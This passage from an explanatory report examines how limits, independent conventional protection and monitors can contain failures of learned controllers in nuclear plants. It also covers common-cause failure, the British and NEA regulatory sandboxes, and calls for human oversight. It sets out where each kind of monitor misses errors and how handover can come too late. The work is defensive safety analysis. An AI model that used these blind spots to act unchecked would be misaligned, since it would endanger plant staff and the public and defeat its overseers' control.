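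Khlaaf has also objected to the direction the Department of Energy may be taking. 404 Media reported on a presentation by Rian Bahran, a senior department official, that included a slide estimating less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations" at future AI-controlled plants. Khlaaf called the claims on the slides "quite concerning", particularly in combination with AI-generated safety analysis. The combination matters because at today's plants, an operator or technician may still notice an error years after the reviewers of a safety document missed it. A plant with very few people on site would have fewer chances to catch such errors.

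## How far can limits, monitors and backup systems contain an AI failure?

Human review cannot stop a bad control rod command that takes effect within a second. In such uses, engineers can add equipment that keeps the AI's mistakes from doing harm. Bye (2026) asks in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for a risk conference in July, whether AI can "be used safely even if the AI itself is not safe."

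Bye, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, describes a learned controller from the chemical industry that kept a tank's level steady where a PID controller was inadequate. In a nuclear plant, Bye would first want to restrict what such a controller can read and command, so that engineers can test it for that one job. If it still failed, backup safety systems would deal with the consequences, and the safety claim could rest on them instead of on the AI.

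In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider it intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy from the inside. They think engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and have something else check it while it runs. This suits nuclear plants, which already have protection systems that don't depend on the controllers working correctly, although every kind of protection misses some failures.

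### Output limits and physical constraints

The simplest protection is a limit on what the AI can command, such as a software cap on a setting or a physical stop on a valve. If every output within the limits is safe, nobody has to work out when the AI is wrong.

Limits stop extreme commands, but they miss several other kinds of failure:

- **Failing to act.** A cap on how far a valve can open does not help if the valve should open and the AI keeps it shut.
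- **Bad combinations.** Two settings can each be safe alone and unsafe together, so Adelard requires a demonstration that all combinations are safe. Six settings with 20 possible values each have 64 million combinations.
- **Accumulation.** A controller that may change a flow by only 1 percentage point a second can still change it by 60 points in a minute.

A physical constraint also still works if the software cap has a bug or an intruder has changed it, but it doesn't prevent harm inside the barrier. Locking a robot in a room keeps it from damaging the reactor, but the robot can still knock over other things in the room.

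Tighter limits also remove part of the benefit. Suppose a learned controller adjusts a flow, the ideal adjustment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%, and the benefit is proportional to how much of that adjustment the controller can make. With a cap of c percent, the average adjustment is

c − c²/20

compared with 5% when there is no cap. A cap of 5% halves the largest possible mistake and keeps 75% of the benefit. A cap of 2% keeps only 36%. In this example the first restrictions are cheap and the later ones expensive, so a plant has good reason to find out how large a mistake it can really tolerate before it picks a cap.

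### Independent conventional protection

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, show how to add a learned controller to a plant that already has a working one. The plant keeps both its old controller and its independent safety function, such as the reactor trip system. A new monitor checks the plant's state in every control cycle and assigns the next cycle to either the AI or the old controller. If the AI pushes the plant toward a limit, the old controller takes over, and if that fails, the safety function shuts the process down.

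This arrangement can catch any AI error that shows up in the plant's measurements early enough, whatever caused it, but it misses errors that don't affect those measurements. For example, a trip system measures things like pressure and neutron flux, so it will not react when a maintenance model leaves a worn backup pump in service.

A monitor matters to safety even when a separate trip system backs it up, because it can prevent needless shutdowns, which carry a small risk of core damage. Winther and Fredriksen argue that with a separate safety function in place, a misbehaving AI is mainly a reliability problem because it causes needless shutdowns instead of accidents, but this slightly understates the risk for a reactor. In the earlier examples, one trip in a million led to core damage. At that rate, a learned controller that caused a needless trip every month would add 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year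 to the core damage frequency, which is more than the NRC would normally consider for a change to a plant's licensing basis. If the monitor returned control to the old controller in time on 95% of those occasions, the increase would be 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

Some processes have no separate safety function. Winther and Fredriksen think a learned controller can still be acceptable there if engineers can prove that the monitor will hand over to the old controller before the process becomes unsafe, that the old controller can then keep the process safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

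Whether a handover happens early enough depends on how fast the process changes. Suppose a process becomes unsafe at 350°C, the monitor switches control from the AI to the old controller at 340°C, and the old controller needs 15 seconds to stop a rise in temperature. If the temperature is rising by 0.5°C a second, it peaks at 347.5°C. At 1°C a second, it reaches 355°C, which is above the limit. To prevent this, the monitor would have to switch below 335°C, so the AI would lose another 5°C of its working range to guard against an event that may be rare.

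### Three kinds of monitor

Adelard sorts monitors by what they watch: the AI's surroundings, its internal state or its behavior.

An environment monitor checks whether the AI is operating in the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. It can catch a disconnected sensor, an overly dark camera image or a plant mode absent from the training data. It misses any error the AI makes under ordinary conditions. It can also miss an unusual combination, such as high power with low coolant flow, when each reading is normal on its own. In the Illinois heat-exchanger study, every altered input lay within its normal operating range, so a simple range check would have passed them all.

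More sophisticated detectors compare new inputs with the training data as a whole. They depend on that data being representative, which is often in doubt, and Adelard advises against relying on them heavily. A plant could restrict the AI to inputs it has been tested on, but would lose its ability to handle new cases, which is often the reason for using AI. Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings, for example by installing more lamps if a camera system fails in poor light.

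A health monitor checks for signs of uncertainty inside the model. It can do this by altering the input slightly and seeing whether the answer holds. If a tiny change in vibration moves a pump's estimated remaining life from 14 months to three, staff should distrust both numbers. But a model that has learned the wrong pattern can also give stable answers. If it relies on the electrical hum of one unit's sensors, it may estimate 14 months every time. Health monitors are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs, so they share many of its weaknesses.

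A behavior monitor checks the AI's output and can reject a physically impossible prediction or a command that would take the plant outside a known safe range. It misses plausible errors, such as a mistaken pump rating that looks reasonable. It can also reject good answers. Winther and Fredriksen point out that if a monitor discards every output it cannot approve, including those better than a conventional controller's, it limits how clever the AI can be. Monitoring the plant's state instead of the AI's commands gives the AI more freedom but leaves less time to intervene.

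When there is time, software can test the AI's plan before anyone carries it out. Adelard suggests running the planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, which catches plans that have bad results in the simulation. But if the twin is a learned model trained on the same data as the AI, both may be wrong about the same conditions.

For some tasks, the monitor may have to be an AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of perception, where checking whether a program has correctly recognized an object usually requires another program that can recognize objects. They want the checker to be different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. This is difficult to achieve because the reliability of any learned model is hard to demonstrate.

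### Where control goes after an alarm

Detecting a failure helps only if another system or a person can take over. Adelard expects that usually no conventional system can do the AI's job, because otherwise the plant would have installed it instead. Control therefore passes to a person, who may have been watching screens for months without incident. Power control is a partial exception, since an ordinary control loop can hold a reactor's power steady even if a learned one does it better.

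Adelard also separates the conditions in which the system is safe from those in which the AI is effective. If a problem arises but the system is still both safe and effective, it may recover by itself. Monitors should intervene when either safety or effectiveness is compromised. Developers often do not know exactly where the boundaries of these conditions lie. A learned model can also work well in two similar situations but fail in one between them.

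A safe state can also depend on a lot of equipment. A robot arm can often just stop, but a reactor still produces decay heat after it trips, so it needs pumps, water and power to stay safe. An AI that has interfered with any of these may also have compromised the safe state.

### One fault that defeats both the AI and its backup

Suppose an analyst doing a bounding analysis assumes that a learned controller always fails, and that an independent backup fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together with probability

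1 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

But now suppose that 5% of the AI's failures come from bad sensor data that also disables the backup. Perhaps both rely on the same thermometer. In those cases the backup is certain to fail, and in the rest it fails once in 1,000, so

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.051

and the pair fails about once in 20 demands, or 51 times as often as before. This is a common-cause failure.

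A better backup is almost no help here:

| Share of AI failures that also disable the backup | Pair's failure rate, backup fails 1 in 1,000 | Pair's failure rate, backup fails 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91 | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

At 5%, making the backup a thousand times more reliable changes the result by about 2%. Giving it a separate sensor of a different type could do far more, if that sensor doesn't share a power supply, a calibration procedure or a network connection with the original.

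The percentage of AI failures that also disable the backup is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, engineers would need to observe 2,995 AI failures without one that also disabled the backup. No plant will collect that many, so engineers have to argue for independence mostly from the design, by examining which sensors, software, power supplies and people the two systems share. Bye warns of "hidden links" and wonders whether there will be common-cause failures that nobody is thinking about yet. An analysis that cautiously assumes the AI always fails can still be wrong about whether the backup is independent.

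### One model at many reactors

A learned model can be a common cause of failure. If 20 reactors use the same controller, a bad update or an unusual heat wave could make it fail at all of them on the same day.

Twenty simultaneous reactor trips could be more dangerous than 20 spread over a year, because the reactors share a power grid. Each reactor has its own trip system and cooling pumps, and if these backups were independent, the expected number of core damage accidents would be the same in both cases. But large reactors produce around 1,000 megawatts of electricity each, and a grid that can easily cope with losing one or two of them may not cope with losing 20,000 megawatts at once. If the grid failed, all 20 plants would lose the outside power that normally runs their cooling equipment and would depend on their emergency supplies. They might also compete for the same few specialists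 who understand the controller.

Installing each update at one plant some months before the others is a cheap defense against bad updates, but it would not catch a flaw that stays hidden until a heat wave. To protect against such a flaw, some plants would need to run a different controller or keep one as a backup, and the industry would lose part of the savings from sharing a model.

### The British sandbox

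British regulators have tried out this approach in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a realistic but hypothetical project together and no license depends on the outcome. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the first such sandbox in nuclear regulation worldwide, which ONR and the Environment Agency ran. Their original report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, covers two mock cases, for which Adelard drafted parts of the safety arguments.

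In one case, an AI would help find defects in important structures. Human inspectors, supported by modeling, detect about 90% of such defects. The AI could act as an adviser that recommends places to inspect, or as a supervisor that can cancel inspections on its own. Suppose it misses 20% of defects, independently of the inspectors. As a second check on everything they examine, it would reduce the share of missed defects from 10% to 2%. If inspectors examined only the places it selected, they would find 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of defects and miss 28%.

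The participants accepted AI as one input to a panel of human experts, and suggested that a panel member represent its output in discussions. They could imagine the AI making decisions directly, but, at least at first, only where nothing important depended on them. For the structures that matter most to safety, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument, although it might help show how cautious the existing safety margins are.

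In the other case, a robot would process highly radioactive material in a glove box, either guided by a person while the AI prevented collisions, or working by itself under remote supervision. For autonomous work, the key change participants identified was replacing the glove box with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. They also considered a weaker arm. With strong enough containment, the plant would not need to predict how the AI will move. But according to the workshop notes, the robot could also change the form of the material or bring in a substance that makes a chain reaction easier. The containment would not prevent that, so the plant would need separate limits on what the robot handles.

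The participants also wanted protection that does not use AI, automatic shutdown to a safe state that gives an operator enough time to decide what to do, and monitors that detect side effects. For instance, an unexpected increase in radioactive waste could reveal that the robot was working badly even if each movement looked normal. The regulators acknowledged that some of these measures would be hard to add to existing facilities.

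They rejected any numerical reliability claim for the AI itself. Where its failure could have significant consequences, they advised analysts to assume failure, with the "probability of failure of the AI component set to 1". They also suggested letting several models vote. If a structure is flagged when at least two of four models detect a defect, and each model independently misses 20% of defects, the group misses only 2.7%. If they all miss the same defects, the group still misses 20%. Under the rule, analysts assume that every model fails, so voting cannot support a safety claim in either case, though it could still reduce needless alarms and stops.

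The participants also thought AI that keeps learning during operation was unlikely to be justifiable for safety uses. They seem to disagree with Winther and Fredriksen, who argue that if the safety case treats the AI as a black box, it doesn't matter whether the AI keeps changing. This argument holds if the surrounding protection works for every possible output. But an AI that learns badly could trigger that protection much more often, and British license conditions control modifications and operating instructions. Freezing the model is easier for a first installation.

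### ONR's second sandbox

The pilot took eight months, and its findings were not formal regulatory positions. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) reports on a second project, with companies including Sellafield and the builder of Hinkley Point C. The project examined two uses of image-recognition models, finding defects in radiographs and sorting radioactive waste. These models perform a single task after training on labeled examples.

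This time the participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation. In some of the cases, little depended on the AI because other steps in the work would partly make up for its failure. The finding is encouraging for these applications, but it is weaker evidence for uses that rely more on the AI. ONR also sees "indications" that a suitable design around the AI may be enough to show adequate safety in some applications.

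The second project suggested that a plant could begin with strict controls, count the AI's errors in early operation, and gradually remove controls that prove unnecessary. If staff checked 300 sorted items and found no mistakes, they could claim with 95% confidence that the AI missorted fewer than about 1% of items, provided that later waste resembled the sample. Relaxing the limits could recover some of the benefit lost to them, but the plant would then have to estimate how often the AI fails, which the original rule did not require.

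### The Nuclear Energy Agency exercise

The sandbox idea has since spread internationally. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, is running a series of exercises called RegLab until September 2027. Sefta and Smeatham (2025) stress in *International Regulatory Sandbox* that taking part is not a shortcut through regulation and does not mean that regulators endorse a technology.

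The first full exercise concerned an AI that monitors live data from many sensors for unusual behavior. About 30 regulators, plant operators, suppliers and technologists from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. The mock case had four aims: detecting faults early, understanding how the plant's risk changes from day to day, scheduling maintenance according to risk, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits.

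The last aim is much harder to defend than the first. If an anomaly detector is added to an otherwise unchanged plant and misses a fault, the plant is roughly as safe as it was without the detector, as long as people keep looking for faults themselves. The same miss is more dangerous if operators have moved the plant closer to a limit because they trust the detector, since they have used up some of the margin meant to protect the plant when the AI fails. In the temperature example, running at 340°C instead of 330°C would halve the distance to the unsafe temperature and, at a steady rate of rise, the time available to the backup.

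According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, a summary of the 2026 report, participants saw potential for better safety margins, earlier detection and lower costs. They found explainability alone insufficient for high-consequence uses, so they wanted defense in depth to remain the foundation and the AI's reasoning to come with figures an auditor could check.

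The American Nuclear Society reports that the participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for operation closer to the limits. A physics model or a set of fixed rules could confirm the AI's output, or the AI could serve only as a second opinion on a conventional analysis. The participants also proposed tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions covered by its training data, and independent verification of that data. These demands are sensible, but someone still has to decide how strong each barrier must be. The NEA recommends that working groups write guidance on the practical boundaries of AI use, methods for testing it, and ways to manage the remaining risk with defense in depth.

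### Bye's condition

Bye gives a qualified yes to the question of whether unsafe AI can be used safely. Bye thinks the field is not ready for AI-based methods in the systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency, since the industry has been skeptical of even ordinary digital equipment there. Elsewhere, confining the AI and backing it up with conventional systems may allow many uses. But Bye's main conclusion is that AI should not operate in safety systems or in the control loop without human oversight.

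Winther and Fredriksen deliberately leave the interaction between people and AI out of their analysis. Bye, who works at the same institute, includes people because some design assumptions always turn out to be wrong. Limits, monitors and backups, even truly independent ones, are all built on such assumptions. But people who only monitor a system for years may lose the skill to step in, and Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Bye therefore wants designers to define the operators' role from the start and test it in simulated conditions before the AI is installed.
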